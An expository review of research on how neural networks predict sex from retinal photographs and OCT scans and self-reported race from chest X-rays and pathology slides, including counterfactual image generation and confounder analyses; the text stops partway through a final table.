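A fundus photograph shows the retina from the front. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses reflected light to show the retina's layers in cross-section. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, trained networks on both kinds of image from an eye clinic in Bern, including poor-quality images and images of eyes with many kinds of disease.

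The AUC for sex was 0.80 for fundus photographs, 0.84 for single cross-sections and 0.90 for full scans of 49 cross-sections. It rose to 0.95 among full scans that were at least mostly healthy. Heat maps of the cross-sections mainly highlighted the choroid, a layer of blood vessels beneath the retina. Munk and colleagues say the choroid is thicker in men.

Some evidence for the choroid's role does not depend on heat maps. Fluid in or under the retina hardly affected the predictions, with an AUC of 0.87 compared with 0.88 for healthy cross-sections. In scans with deposits or abnormal tissue beneath the retina, where the choroid is often damaged too, the AUC dropped to 0.73. Age may explain part of this difference, since such damage is more common in older people and the network was less accurate in people over 60 anyway.

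The choroid could also matter in ordinary photographs, because tessellation occurs where its vessels show through. Yamashita's color measurements and Munk's heat maps may therefore partly reflect the same tissue, though none of these studies tested that connection.

Munk and colleagues also checked 260 predictions from fundus photographs by hand. The network was right 145 times and wrong 61 times when the disc and macula were visible, and right 25 times and wrong 29 times when they were not. The researchers concluded that better-than-chance prediction is possible only if both structures are visible. The 54 photographs in the second group are too few to establish that, and Betzler's AUC of 0.69 without the disc suggests that the rest of the retina contains at least a weak signal.

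### Fourteen hypotheses

By 2021 there was reasonable evidence about where the signal might be, but very little about what it was. In a 2023 *PNAS Nexus* paper, Delavari and colleagues tried to derive specific measurements from a network in four phases, using new images at each stage of testing.

In the first phase, the researchers trained a network on photographs of healthy eyes. This phase used 4,746 photographs in total, some from a public dataset and some from a Vancouver hospital. The network's AUC was 0.658 on test photographs from the public dataset and 0.728 on those from the hospital. An otherwise identical network trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing.

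In the second phase, they made heat maps and altered photographs to exaggerate the features the network associated with each sex. The heat maps highlighted the disc, the vessels and, to some extent, the fovea. To make the network rate a photograph as more male, the software added thick, vessel-like tubes and sharpened the disc. The heat maps came from Guided Grad-CAM, a method that failed Adebayo and colleagues' test with random parameters, so the maps might have highlighted vessels and disc edges regardless of what the network had learned.

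Delavari and colleagues drew 14 hypotheses from these pictures. They predicted that the disc would be larger, brighter and sharper at the edge in men than in women, and that the tissue around it would be darker. Men's vessels would cover more of the whole retina, of each quarter and of the macula. Their vessel network would have more branch points, more branches and a greater total length, and the vessel-free zone at the fovea would be smaller.

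The third phase tested these predictions on 100 new photographs. The fourth retested the successful ones on 400 more, this time correcting for the number of tests. The table shows the effect sizes for the nine retested features.

| Feature | d in 100 photographs | d in 400 photographs | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of branch points | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Number of branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
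| Brightness around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Vessel coverage, upper quarter on the temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Disc area | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessel coverage, lower quarter on the temple side | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
| Size of the vessel-free zone | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| Vessel coverage, whole retina | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |

Every effect shrank, most of them by a lot, as one should expect when features are selected using a small sample. With 100 photographs, a difference had to reach about d = 0.33 to pass. A feature with a true effect size of 0.25 could therefore pass only if chance exaggerated it, and it would fail about two times in three. If the network's signal is made of many differences this small, the third phase would discard most of them. Delavari and colleagues deliberately kept the sample small so that only the largest effects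 would pass.

The verified differences are also small. Men averaged 349 branch points and women 333, while individuals typically differed from the average for their sex by about 55. A second network traced the vessels to produce these counts, so anything that made thin vessels easier to trace would have raised the counts.

The verification is a little less solid than it sounds. The reported p-values match one-sided tests, which count a difference only if it lies in the predicted direction. That is defensible because the team had stated the directions beforehand, but total length and vessel coverage would have missed the 5% threshold with ordinary two-sided tests. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) also report in their preprint, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, that the 400 photographs came from only 297 patients, and two eyes of one person are not independent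 evidence.

The third phase also has a discrepancy. Ten features had p-values below 0.05, although the text reports nine. Vessel coverage of the macula was among the ten, but the team did not retest it, which is unfortunate because other researchers had often pointed to the macula.

The preprint also used a different type of network from the journal article, yet it reports the same five features with the same effect sizes. Both networks may have suggested the same hypotheses, or the hypotheses may have come from the first network, which the second then replaced. Either way, the measurements don't depend on the network, because branches can be counted without it.

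### Teaching people the features

Delavari and colleagues next asked whether people could learn to see these differences. They showed 100 pairs of photographs, each with one man's retina and one woman's, to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people without medical expertise, and asked which retina was the man's. The ophthalmologists chose correctly 51.6% of the time. Everyone then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the new features followed by 50 practice pairs with feedback. On another 100 pairs without feedback, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the others 66.2%.

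Years of looking at retinas evidently gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with research on sexing day-old chicks, a skill long thought to require great experience. Once researchers identified one simple feature and explained it to beginners, the beginners quickly did as well as professionals.

An AUC measures how often someone can correctly choose between a man's and a woman's photograph, so 66% here corresponds to an AUC of 0.66. Dieck's quiz used single photographs, which are harder. People with the same ability would be right about 61% of the time on those, still clearly better than the quiz average of 54%.

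It is less certain that the five features caused the improvement. Everyone was taught the features and also practiced, so some of the improvement could have come from cues people noticed on their own while practicing. A group that practiced without being told about the features would have helped settle this.

### How much of the signal has a name?

The formulas for combining small differences give a rough estimate. For the five verified features,

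D² = 0.299² + 0.272² + 0.243² + 0.206² + 0.194² = 0.30

so D is 0.55 and the AUC is Φ(0.55/√2), or about 0.65. The best networks reach 0.97, which requires a D² of about 7.1. On that scale, the five features account for roughly 4% of the separation between men and women. It would take about 113 independent features with d = 0.25 to account for all of it.

Even 0.65 is too high, because the calculation treats the features as independent. The number of branch points, the number of branches and the total vessel length measure nearly the same property. Counting only the strongest of these three reduces D² to 0.19 and the AUC to 0.62. People reached a higher AUC, 0.66, after training, which is another reason to suspect that they learned something besides the five features.

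Yamashita's features would separate the sexes better if the result replicated. Their AUC of 0.78 corresponds to a D² of about 1.2, a sixth of that needed to match the best networks. But that estimate comes from 112 young adults, and the sharp drop in effect sizes between Delavari's two samples is a good reason not to rely on it.

The five features could account for much more of the performance of Delavari's own network. Its AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 correspond to D² values of about 0.33 and 0.74, so five independent features could account for somewhere between 40% and 90% of its performance. But this network had learned only a small part of what there is to learn. The Google team trained on about 540 times as many photographs, and pictures made with Delavari's network can't show cues that only a stronger network has found.

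A study at the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute, inspired by a network, found measurable differences between men's and women's retinas. The team did not add or remove vessel branches in a photograph to see whether the network changed its answer. The study therefore supports a narrower claim than the institute's own article, *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), which presents the work as revealing how AI tells the sexes apart.

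### Diabetic eyes

The same group later studied diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's small vessels caused by diabetes. For *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025), they selected 2,967 photographs of affected eyes from EyePACS. They matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, disease severity and average blood sugar, so that a network could not easily use those facts to guess sex. The ethnicity match was imperfect, with 240 photographs from white men and 136 from white women.

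The researchers trained two networks, one starting from a network for everyday photographs and the other from a network that had already learned to tell sex from healthy eyes. The first reached an AUC of 0.72 and the second 0.75. The heat maps mostly highlighted the macula for women, and the disc and large vessels for men. The researchers suggest that the disease may develop differently in each sex, and that women might be more prone to swelling of the macula and men to the advanced form in which fragile new vessels grow.

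That would matter for treatment, but the evidence for it is weak. The maps again came from Guided Grad-CAM, and the team did not count swollen maculas or new vessels in either sex. They think the pattern differs from the one in healthy eyes, where their earlier maps looked similar for men and women. But the BagNet study, which was not about diabetes, had already linked the disc with "male" and the macula with "female", so the split may have little to do with the disease.

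### Where the results conflict

The evidence is broadest for the vessels near the optic disc. Kim's erasure experiment, Dieck's occlusion maps, Yamashita's measurements and Delavari's branch counts all point to them. Yamashita and Dieck both found differences in the vessels' course, while Delavari found a difference in the amount of branching. Delavari and colleagues did not test angles, so their results neither confirm nor contradict Yamashita's and Dieck's. The angles can't be essential if a BagNet, which can't compare distant vessels, does nearly as well as other networks.

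The evidence about the fovea is harder to reconcile. Erasing it lowered the AUC in Kim's study, and Munk's network did best on cross-sections close to it. But Dieck and colleagues found no structural difference there, and the vessel-free zone failed Delavari's second test with an effect size of practically zero. Munk and colleagues cite research that found smaller foveas in men than in women, based partly on OCT scans that show the finest vessels. Ordinary photographs show those vessels poorly, so Delavari's estimate of the zone may have been too crude.

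Color looks like the plainest contradiction. Yamashita and colleagues found women's retinas brighter around the disc and Delavari and colleagues found men's darker there, which amounts to the same thing. Dieck and colleagues found no color difference. Kim and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.97 after processing that, they say, left only shapes to work with. The teams had prepared their photographs differently, however:

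| Team | Preparation of the photographs | Effect on a brightness difference |
|---|---|---|
| Yamashita and colleagues | Measured the color values themselves | Keeps it |
| Dieck and colleagues | Subtracted a blurred copy of the photograph | Removes it wherever it covers a broad area |
| Kim and colleagues | Gave each color channel the same average and spread | Removes it only if it covers the whole retina |
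| Delavari and colleagues | Gave each grayscale photograph the same average | Removes it only if it covers the whole retina |

Suppose the tissue around the disc has a brightness of 100 in a typical man and 110 in a typical woman, and a vessel crossing it is 20 units darker than the tissue. Subtracting a blurred copy of the photograph removes roughly the local average brightness, which leaves the tissue close to 0 and the vessel close to −20 in both people. The vessel now stands out clearly, but the difference between the man and the woman is gone. A network trained on photographs processed this way would have to use the vessels, and researchers would see them highlighted in its occlusion maps.

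Kim's method works on the photograph as a whole. It would remove the difference of 10 if the entire retina were darker in men, but would keep most of it if only the tissue around the disc were darker. The result therefore shows that a network can tell male from female retinas without overall color, but darkness around the disc could still have contributed.

Dieck and colleagues attribute the missing color difference to their image processing. Predictions from the original and processed photographs overlapped little, which suggests that the networks relied on different information in each case. A stricter test would be to train the same type of network on the same photographs prepared in each of these ways and measure how much each preparation reduces accuracy.

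## Can generated images show what a network responds to?

A heat map can show that a network relies on the optic disc, but not whether it responds to the disc's size, color or edge. A counterfactual image can suggest which feature matters. It is a generated version of a real image, changed just enough to alter the network's prediction. Suppose a woman's retinal photograph is changed until the network classifies it as male. If the disc grows, disc size becomes a hypothesis that researchers can test by measuring real discs. Unlike feature visualization, this method starts from a patient's image, so people can compare the original and changed versions side by side.

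### How to make a counterfactual image

1. Train a classifier to predict the label, and check that it works on new patients.
2. Train a generator, a second network that produces realistic images of the same kind.
3. Use the generator to change an image until the classifier's prediction moves.
4. Penalize all other changes, so that the rest of the anatomy, the lighting and the camera's traces stay the same.
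5. Ask people to describe the difference between the two versions.
6. Measure that difference on real images, without either network.

Steps 3 and 4 pull in opposite directions. One simple way to write the compromise is as a cost that the software tries to make as small as possible:

cost = (S(x′) − target)² + λ × distance(x, x′)

Here x is the original image, x′ is the changed image, S is the classifier's score, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for differing from the original.

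The generator is necessary because the smallest change that alters a network's prediction is often a faint pattern that people can't see. Images altered this way, known as adversarial examples, look unchanged but get a different prediction. A generator mostly limits the changes to ones that could occur in a real image. Researchers use two main types of generator. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator trains against a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images step by step.

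### Checking a feature on real photographs

Diabetic macular edema is a swelling of the macula that can cause blindness. Diagnosing it properly takes an OCT scan, but screening programs often have only a fundus photograph. Graders therefore look for hard exudates, yellow fatty deposits that are an unreliable sign of swelling. A network trained on the graders' labels detected the edema with an AUC of 0.74. The same type of network, trained on the same photographs with labels from OCT scans, reached 0.85, so it had evidently learned a sign that the graders did not use.

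In *Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation* (2020), Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan and colleagues tried to find that sign using 7,072 photographs, each paired with an OCT scan. They first retrained the network on circular crops of the photographs and found that most of the information lay around the fovea. Grad-CAM maps also highlighted the macula for the network trained on OCT labels, but highlighted the exudates for the one trained on graders' labels.

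To find out what was different there, they trained a CycleGAN, a type of GAN that learns two translations at once. One translation, g, adds the disease to a healthy photograph x, and the other, f, removes it from a diseased photograph y. Training favors translations that undo each other:

f(g(x)) ≈ x and g(f(y)) ≈ y

This discourages needless changes, because the second translation would have to reverse them. But a CycleGAN can encode information in patterns that nobody notices. Narayanaswamy and colleagues therefore tested the translated images on a classifier that was not used to train the generator. If its AUC is 0.85 on the original photographs, a perfect swap of healthy and diseased would lower it to 0.15. The AUC fell, and fell further as they repeated each translation up to four times.

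Repeating the translations also made the changes easier to see. As expected, exudates appeared as g added the disease and faded as f removed it. The fovea also brightened with g and darkened with f. The change in the fovea was too subtle to see after one translation, although one translation seemed to be enough to change the classifier's predictions.

The researchers then measured the colors in real photographs. They drew ten concentric circles around the fovea, recorded the average red, green and blue in each, and trained two simple classifiers on those 30 numbers. The table shows the better classifier's result.

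| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Presence of exudates | 0.741 |
| Colors around the fovea | 0.763 |
| Both | 0.822 |
| Network using the photograph itself | 0.847 |

On the D² scale from the earlier calculations, exudates and color together account for roughly 80% of the network's separation between healthy and diseased eyes. The five verified sex differences in the retina accounted for about 4%. However, the 30 color values contain more than the brightness of the fovea, so the simple classifiers may also have used another color difference. The scores also come from the images the team used for tuning, so the finding still needed to be confirmed on new patients.

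### Separating the changes

A CycleGAN makes all its changes at once, so a conspicuous change can distract people from a subtle one. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) separates the changes with a method called StylEx. The StylEx generator has many numeric controls that each tend to change one aspect of the image. During training, it has to reproduce each image closely enough that the classifier gives the copy a similar score.

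The team turned each control up and down, one at a time, on many images and kept the controls that most often changed the prediction by more than 0.15. An ophthalmologist or a chest radiologist then described each visual change, and the full panel, which also included social scientists and engineers, discussed why it might be associated with the label. The table shows the main findings for the eight tasks.

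| Image and task | AUC | Change that raises the prediction | Panel's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer eye: cataract | 0.87 | Spokes in the lens, dimmer reflection from the retina | Known |
| Outer eye: low hemoglobin | 0.79 | Fainter vessels on the eye's surface | Known |
| | | Thicker eyeliner | Likely confounded |
| Outer eye: high HbA1c | 0.70 | Paler eyelid margin | Possibly new |
| | | Thinner pale ring around the cornea | Likely due to patient selection |
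| Retina: smoking | 0.71 | Wider veins | Known |
| Retina: high systolic pressure | 0.78 | Narrower arteries | Known |
| Retina: male sex | 0.94 | More visible vessels in the choroid | Unexpected, possibly due to the dataset |
| Chest X-ray: abnormality | 0.97 | Larger left side of the heart, wider central chest | Known |
| | | Different exposure | Likely confounded |
| Chest X-ray: Black race | 0.96 | More conspicuous bones | Cause unclear |
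| | | Lower collarbones, smaller upper lungs | Likely confounded |

The known signs are a useful control. Doctors can see the spokes of a cataract, so a method that failed to find them would not deserve much trust on hidden signals.

Eyeliner is the best example of what generated images add. Researchers could easily have mistaken a heat map that highlighted the eyelid for evidence of a biological signal. Lang and colleagues had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and thicker eyeliner made it more likely to predict "female". Low hemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so makeup probably helped the classifier predict sex and age, and through them hemoglobin.

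The panel's explanations are less secure than its descriptions. The panel expected bedside X-rays, which typically show high collarbones, to be more common among Black patients. But raising the collarbones lowered the prediction of Black race. The panel then suggested that this dataset had relatively many white patients among its bedside X-rays. That may be right, but it needs a separate test, because this kind of explanation could fit a change in either direction. The published account also contradicts itself on exposure. Underexposed X-rays raise the prediction of abnormality in the abstract, but overexposed ones raise it in the results.

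Lang and colleagues intended to explain only classifiers with an AUC of about 0.8 or more, but two of the eight were close to 0.7. The paler eyelid margin, one of the more interesting candidates for a new sign, came from the weakest of the eight. The panel suspected changes in the eyelid's oil glands, which are more often diseased in people with diabetes, but also mentioned makeup and irritants. For some other controls, the experts could see that the image changed but could not say what the change was.

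### Realistic images and accurate ones

Menten, Holland and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Healthy Retinal Aging with Deep Learning*, generated OCT scans that showed the same eye at another age or as the opposite sex. They trained a GAN on one right-eye scan from each of 46,444 UK Biobank participants, after excluding people who reported serious eye disease. The discriminator estimated age and sex as well as realism, so the generator had to match the requested age and sex. Because there was no separate classifier to explain, the images show which features are associated with age and sex in these scans. A network that predicts sex might use only some of those features.

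When Menten and colleagues turned women's scans into men's, the pit at the fovea consistently became slightly deeper and steeper. That could help explain why the fovea matters to some sex classifiers even though Delavari and colleagues found practically no difference between the sexes in its vessel-free zone. But Menten and colleagues judged the pit by eye and measured the thickness of the retina's layers rather than the pit itself.

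In the generated scans, those layers changed by only 0.1 to 0.5 micrometers per decade of age, while one pixel was 7 micrometers tall. An average over many scans can reveal such a small change, but a series of images for one person can't show it reliably. The generator matched measurements on real scans well for two thin layers but slightly underestimated the effects of age and sex in two thicker structures. It was trained on only one scan per person, so it learned how older people's eyes differ from younger people's, which may not be how any one eye will age. Some of the changes shown as healthy aging could also be due to early disease.

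Three separate networks, trained on scans from other participants, tested whether the changes had worked. The age network was off by 4.2 years on average, and the sex network was right 79.7% of the time, nearly the same as on real scans. The third network compared each artificially aged right eye with 1,000 left eyes and picked the same person's left eye in 65.8% of cases, so the generator had preserved much of what distinguishes one person's eyes from another's.

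Five ophthalmologists distinguished real scans from generated ones with an average accuracy of 76.6%. Two scored 98% and 94%, partly by looking at the choroid, which the generator drew less convincingly. The choroid is also the layer that Munk and colleagues' heat maps highlighted for sex prediction, so the generated images could be missing part of the difference between men and women.

Diffusion models can produce more convincing fundus photographs. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) added noise to a photograph, stopping halfway through the noising process, and then had the model remove it. At each step, a classifier pushed the image toward "healthy" or "diabetic retinopathy", and a penalty kept it close to the original.

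Ten ophthalmologists and AI researchers were shown sets of two real photographs and one generated photograph, and they identified the generated one 36.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When the generated photographs came from an older method that used no diffusion model, the ophthalmologists identified 90.4% of them. In a second test, five ophthalmologists graded retinopathy with 81% accuracy on real photographs and 78% on generated ones. This result slightly overstates how realistic the generated photographs are, because the team chose ones that most participants had already mistaken for real. Experts could identify the team's generated OCT scans more often than chance.

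A strong penalty left traces of disease in photographs that should have become healthy, while a weak one altered the vessels as well as the disease. An ophthalmologist may recognize the altered vessels as a side effect when the label is retinopathy. If the label were sex, nobody could tell from the picture whether the vessel changes were the signal or a side effect.

The generated images also depend on the classifier. An ordinary classifier produced barely visible lesions, so Ilanchezian and colleagues combined it with one trained to resist adversarial examples. This made the lesions clearer, but they partly reflect what the second classifier had learned, and its balanced accuracy was 74%, compared with 81% for the first.

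### Unused features and missing ones

Suppose men's retinas have both larger discs and more vessel branches than women's, and a classifier uses only the branches. A generator trained on real retinas may have learned that the two go together. When it makes a photograph look more male, it then enlarges the disc too, and people wrongly conclude that the classifier uses disc size. If the generator can't draw thin branches, it may change the prediction in some other way, and people never consider that the classifier uses the branches.

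*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) reports several checks relevant to these errors. The classifier used stained slices of bowel tumors to predict microsatellite instability, a genetic defect in which short, repeated stretches of DNA accumulate mutations. When the diffusion model altered images to look more like tumors with the defect, glands lost their structure, mucus increased and more immune cells appeared. Pathologists already associate all three changes with the defect.

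The team ran the images through three independent classifiers, and the predictions of all three shifted in the intended direction. The changes therefore affected more than one network. But these classifiers were trained on the same set of patients, so they could rely on the same confounders. They could also respond to a feature that the original classifier ignores, like the disc in the example.

Software then counted the types of cells in generated and real tissue. For the bowel tumors, the proportions in generated images did not differ significantly from those in real images of the same class. The breast cancer images matched less well. Those changed from the lobular to the ductal type still had too much connective tissue and too few epithelial cells, although the classifier labeled nearly all of the generated breast images as the opposite type. Comparison with real tissue can catch errors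 of this kind, but showing that the classifier uses a feature requires changing that feature alone.

Žigutytė and colleagues did this approximately for the color of the stain, which varies between hospitals. For each original image (a) and its counterfactual (d), they made two hybrids, one with the old structure and the new stain (b) and one with the new structure and the old stain (c). With S as the classifier's raw score,

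stain effect = ½ × [S(b) − S(a) + S(d) − S(c)]

structure effect = ½ × [S(c) − S(a) + S(d) − S(b)]

If the four scores were 0, 1, 7 and 9 in alphabetical order, stain would account for 1.5 points of the change and structure for 7.5. In the real data, the median increase toward the defect was 8.9, with medians of 7.4 from structure and 1.1 from stain. The software can't separate stain from structure perfectly, but with a gap this large, stain is unlikely to be the main explanation.

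The researchers treat the images as explanations of the classifier rather than as evidence about biology. That is sensible, since the classifier's AUC was only 0.73 and fell to 0.67 on tissue from another collection.

Missing features are harder to deal with. Some lung tumor images kept features of the old cancer type after the classifier's prediction had switched to the new one. Žigutytė and colleagues suggest that the classifier may rely more on other features, but the generator may have been unable to remove the old ones. Researchers can investigate this by having the generator reproduce real images unchanged and then running the classifier on the copies. If the classifier's AUC falls, the generator has probably lost something that the classifier uses, and the counterfactuals can't be expected to show it.

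## How do networks recognize self-reported race in X-rays?

Self-reported race is the category patients give when a hospital asks their race, such as Asian, Black or white. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) treats race as a social, political and legal construct based on how people identify themselves and how others see them. The label doesn't measure genetic ancestry, and there is more genetic variation within races than between them. The researchers chose self-reported race because discrimination depends on perceived race and doctors rarely know a patient's ancestry.

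Networks predict self-reported race from chest X-rays with an AUC of about 0.98, and nobody has found features that account for most of that performance. Radiologists generally assume that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray, but the paper's list of experiments doesn't include a test of radiologists like the one Delavari and colleagues gave ophthalmologists.

### Chest X-rays from three hospitals

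Gichoya and colleagues used 680,201 chest X-rays from 208,991 patients. The images came from three collections: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital (17% Black patients), CheXpert from Stanford (5%) and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta (47%). The team trained a network on each collection and tested it on all three. The table shows the AUC for distinguishing Black patients from the others.

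| Trained on | Tested on Boston | Tested on Stanford | Tested on Emory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.982 | 0.962 | 0.983 |
| Stanford | 0.955 | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| Emory | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.992 |

The Boston network did as well in Atlanta as it did on new patients from its own hospital. Scores for Asian patients at outside hospitals were somewhat lower, between 0.914 and 0.974. A quirk of one hospital, such as the lettering on its X-rays, can't explain these results, but a practice common to many American hospitals still could.

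The signal also appears in other kinds of image. On chest CT scans, a network distinguished Black from white patients with an AUC of 0.96, and it scored 0.90 and 0.87 on two outside collections. The AUC was 0.81 for mammograms and about 0.92 for side views of the neck. For hand X-rays, the paper reports 0.91 in one table and 0.87 in another, each based on only about 140 test images.

In one earlier study, Jabbour and colleagues reached an AUC of only 0.66 for race on 1,296 chest X-rays from one hospital. Gichoya and colleagues suspect the result was low because of the training method, which adjusted only the final layers of the network to that hospital's images.

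### Known differences between patients

If Black patients in a collection tend to be heavier or to have more heart disease, a network could predict race from signs of weight or disease. The team therefore tested how well such facts predict race without the image.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index (Stanford) | 0.55 |
| Breast density (Emory mammograms) | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age (Emory mammograms) | 0.61 |
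| Fourteen disease labels (Boston) | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build (Emory) | 0.65 |
| Network using the chest X-ray (Emory) | 0.99 |

On the D² scale from the earlier calculations, the score of 0.65 for all the covariates together is about 3% of the network's separation. But an X-ray contains much more detail than these records. Body mass index doesn't measure where a person carries fat, and a label such as "pneumonia" doesn't indicate its severity. The low scores therefore rule out the recorded facts as an explanation, but not every underlying physical difference.

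Holding a covariate fixed and checking whether the network can still predict race is more informative. Within each band of body mass index, the AUC stayed between 0.92 and 0.99. On Boston X-rays in which radiologists had found nothing wrong, the AUC for Black patients was about 0.95, as high as on the whole collection.

However, a network trained on Boston X-rays with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75. The paper lists this result in a table but doesn't discuss it in the main text. Taken at face value, it would mean that most of the signal depends on disease, which is hard to reconcile with the AUC of 0.95 on X-rays without any finding. Equalizing the diseases may have required discarding many images, and training on far fewer images would itself lower the AUC. Training another network on an equally small set of randomly chosen X-rays would show whether this explains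 the lower AUC.

The researchers also considered whether a lifetime of poorer health and harsher conditions leaves traces in the body. If so, race should be easier to predict in older patients, because the effects would have had longer to accumulate. They found no appreciable difference between age groups.

Bone density was another possible explanation, since studies have found that it is higher on average in Black Americans than in white Americans. The team capped the brightness of every X-ray at 60% of the maximum, which turns the densest areas a flat gray, and trained new networks. The AUC for Black patients was still 0.96 in Boston and 0.94 at Stanford, so bone brightness is unlikely to be the main cause. The test is weaker evidence against the shape and position of the bones, because a rib can remain visible as a gray outline and the researchers could not check how much bone was left.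 In Lang and colleagues' generated X-rays, more conspicuous bones had raised the prediction of Black race.

### Every region and every scale

The team was no more successful at locating the signal. Radiologists saw no consistent pattern in the heat maps. When the researchers covered the highlighted regions with rectangles, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher. They tested the original network without retraining it on the covered X-rays, so the unfamiliar rectangles may have caused some of the drop.

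They also divided each Boston X-ray into nine equal parts and trained new networks on images with one part removed or on one part alone. Removing any single part hardly affected performance, with AUCs of 0.90 or 0.91 for distinguishing white patients from the others. The next table shows the results for networks trained on only one part, with the cells arranged as on the X-ray. The figures come from the study's preprint, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), *Reading Race*.

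| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Gichoya and colleagues conclude that one ninth of the image is usually almost as good as the whole. That is fair for the top row, where each part alone provides 70% or more of the separation on the D² scale. Each part in the middle row provides a little under half, and the one at the bottom center provides about 4%. The signal is therefore redundant but unevenly spread. The top third of a chest X-ray shows the shoulders, collarbones and upper lungs. Lang and colleagues' generated images had also pointed to the collarbones and upper lungs, although their panel suspected the patient's position was responsible.

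Shrinking the image had little effect at first. At 160 by 160 pixels the AUC was still above 0.95, and at 80 by 80 it was 0.92 for Black patients. At 4 by 4, a total of 16 gray pixels, it was 0.63.

Frequency filtering, which keeps either the coarse shapes or the fine texture, gave the strangest results. The team trained a new network for each filter. With coarse shapes only, performance dropped sharply once the filter's diameter was down to about 10, when the X-ray was little more than a blur. With fine texture only, performance stayed high up to a diameter of 100, although the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. The preprint also reports results for narrow bands of detail, again for white patients:

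| Detail left in the image (filter diameter) | AUC |
|---|---|
| Only 10 to 25 | 0.86 |
| Only 100 to 125 | 0.84 |
| Only 125 to 150 | 0.75 |
| Everything except 10 to 150 | 0.82 |

The first two bands have no waves in common, yet a network can predict race about equally well from either, so no single scale of detail is necessary. The same redundancy makes occlusion maps misleading.

Gichoya and colleagues take this to mean that race will be very hard to remove from medical images, and their results support that. The results don't show that the signal is anatomical, because machine settings and image-processing software can also affect every region and many scales of detail at once.

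### How staff take and process the X-ray

Gichoya and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that such settings explain the result. Their networks worked at outside hospitals, and networks trained on images from one type of equipment or one location also did well. They add that all patients in Boston and at Stanford were X-rayed in the same places and by the same process, presumably regardless of race.

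Even within one hospital, patients don't all get the same kind of X-ray. Those who can stand usually face the detector, with the beam entering from behind. Those too ill to stand are X-rayed in bed from the front, which makes the heart look larger and changes where the collarbones appear. If the share of bedside X-rays differs between racial groups, the view becomes a clue to race.

Lotter (2024), in *Nature Communications*, examined view position and two other acquisition parameters, the contrast window (the range of brightness the image displays) and the field of view. All three influenced networks' predictions of race. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe technical parameters such as view position as major contributors to the recognition of race. However, if changing the contrast changes a prediction, that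 shows only that the network is sensitive to contrast. To learn how much of the AUC of 0.98 depends on contrast, researchers would have to equalize it across all patients, retrain the network and measure how far the AUC falls.

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested how well a related factor, overall brightness, predicts self-reported race. They reduced each of 298,827 X-rays to a list of 255 percentages, one for each shade of gray except pure black. This removes all spatial structure, since shuffling the pixels would not change the list. From these percentages alone, a method that combines many decision trees could still distinguish Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.77.

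That figure probably overstates how well brightness predicts race, because the data combine images from three health systems with the Boston collection. Black patients account for about 18% of the Boston images and 40% of the rest, so a program that only identified which images came from Boston would reach an AUC of about 0.63. Brightness scored 0.66 without the Boston images and 0.60 on the Boston images alone. Its best result within a single source was 0.75, for distinguishing Black patients from all others on Emory X-rays taken with the same machine model and tube voltage.

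Burns and colleagues also trained an ordinary network on complete X-rays from a single model of machine, and it reached 0.99. On the D² scale, the pooled brightness result of 0.77 is about a tenth of the separation that network achieved, and the 0.66 result is about 3%. Even this small part may not come from the machine's settings, because body build also affects how many pixels of each shade an X-ray contains.

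Fixing the tube voltage and exposure as well did not lower the complete-image network's score. The machine was a mobile bedside unit, so view position probably varied little too. Most of the signal therefore remains after accounting for brightness, voltage, exposure and machine model. The patient's posture and real differences in anatomy could still contribute, as could the contrast window and field of view. Lotter's findings are a good reason to match patients on those settings before looking for a biological cause.

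### Race in retinas and tissue samples

Pigment is an obvious possible cue in retinal photographs because it affects the background color. Coyner and colleagues (2023), in *JAMA Ophthalmology*, tried to remove this cue by converting photographs of premature infants' retinas to maps of the blood vessels. Networks could still tell Black infants from white ones, even after the researchers made all the vessels equally bright and equally wide. However, the maps were made by software, which may trace vessels differently on light and dark backgrounds.

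In the largest study of this kind, *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.3 million microscope slides of stained tissue from 25 organs, taken from 257,322 patients of a New York health system. The average AUC was 0.83 for sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for self-reported race. Race was most predictable from skin, with an AUC of 0.79, and least predictable from the pancreas, where the AUC of 0.53 was barely better than guessing.

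The same laboratories stained and scanned the slides centrally, which removes some of the differences in processing that plague collections from many hospitals. Chen and colleagues then tried to rule out other causes:

| Test | Average AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.662 |
| Training with racial groups balanced | 0.644 |
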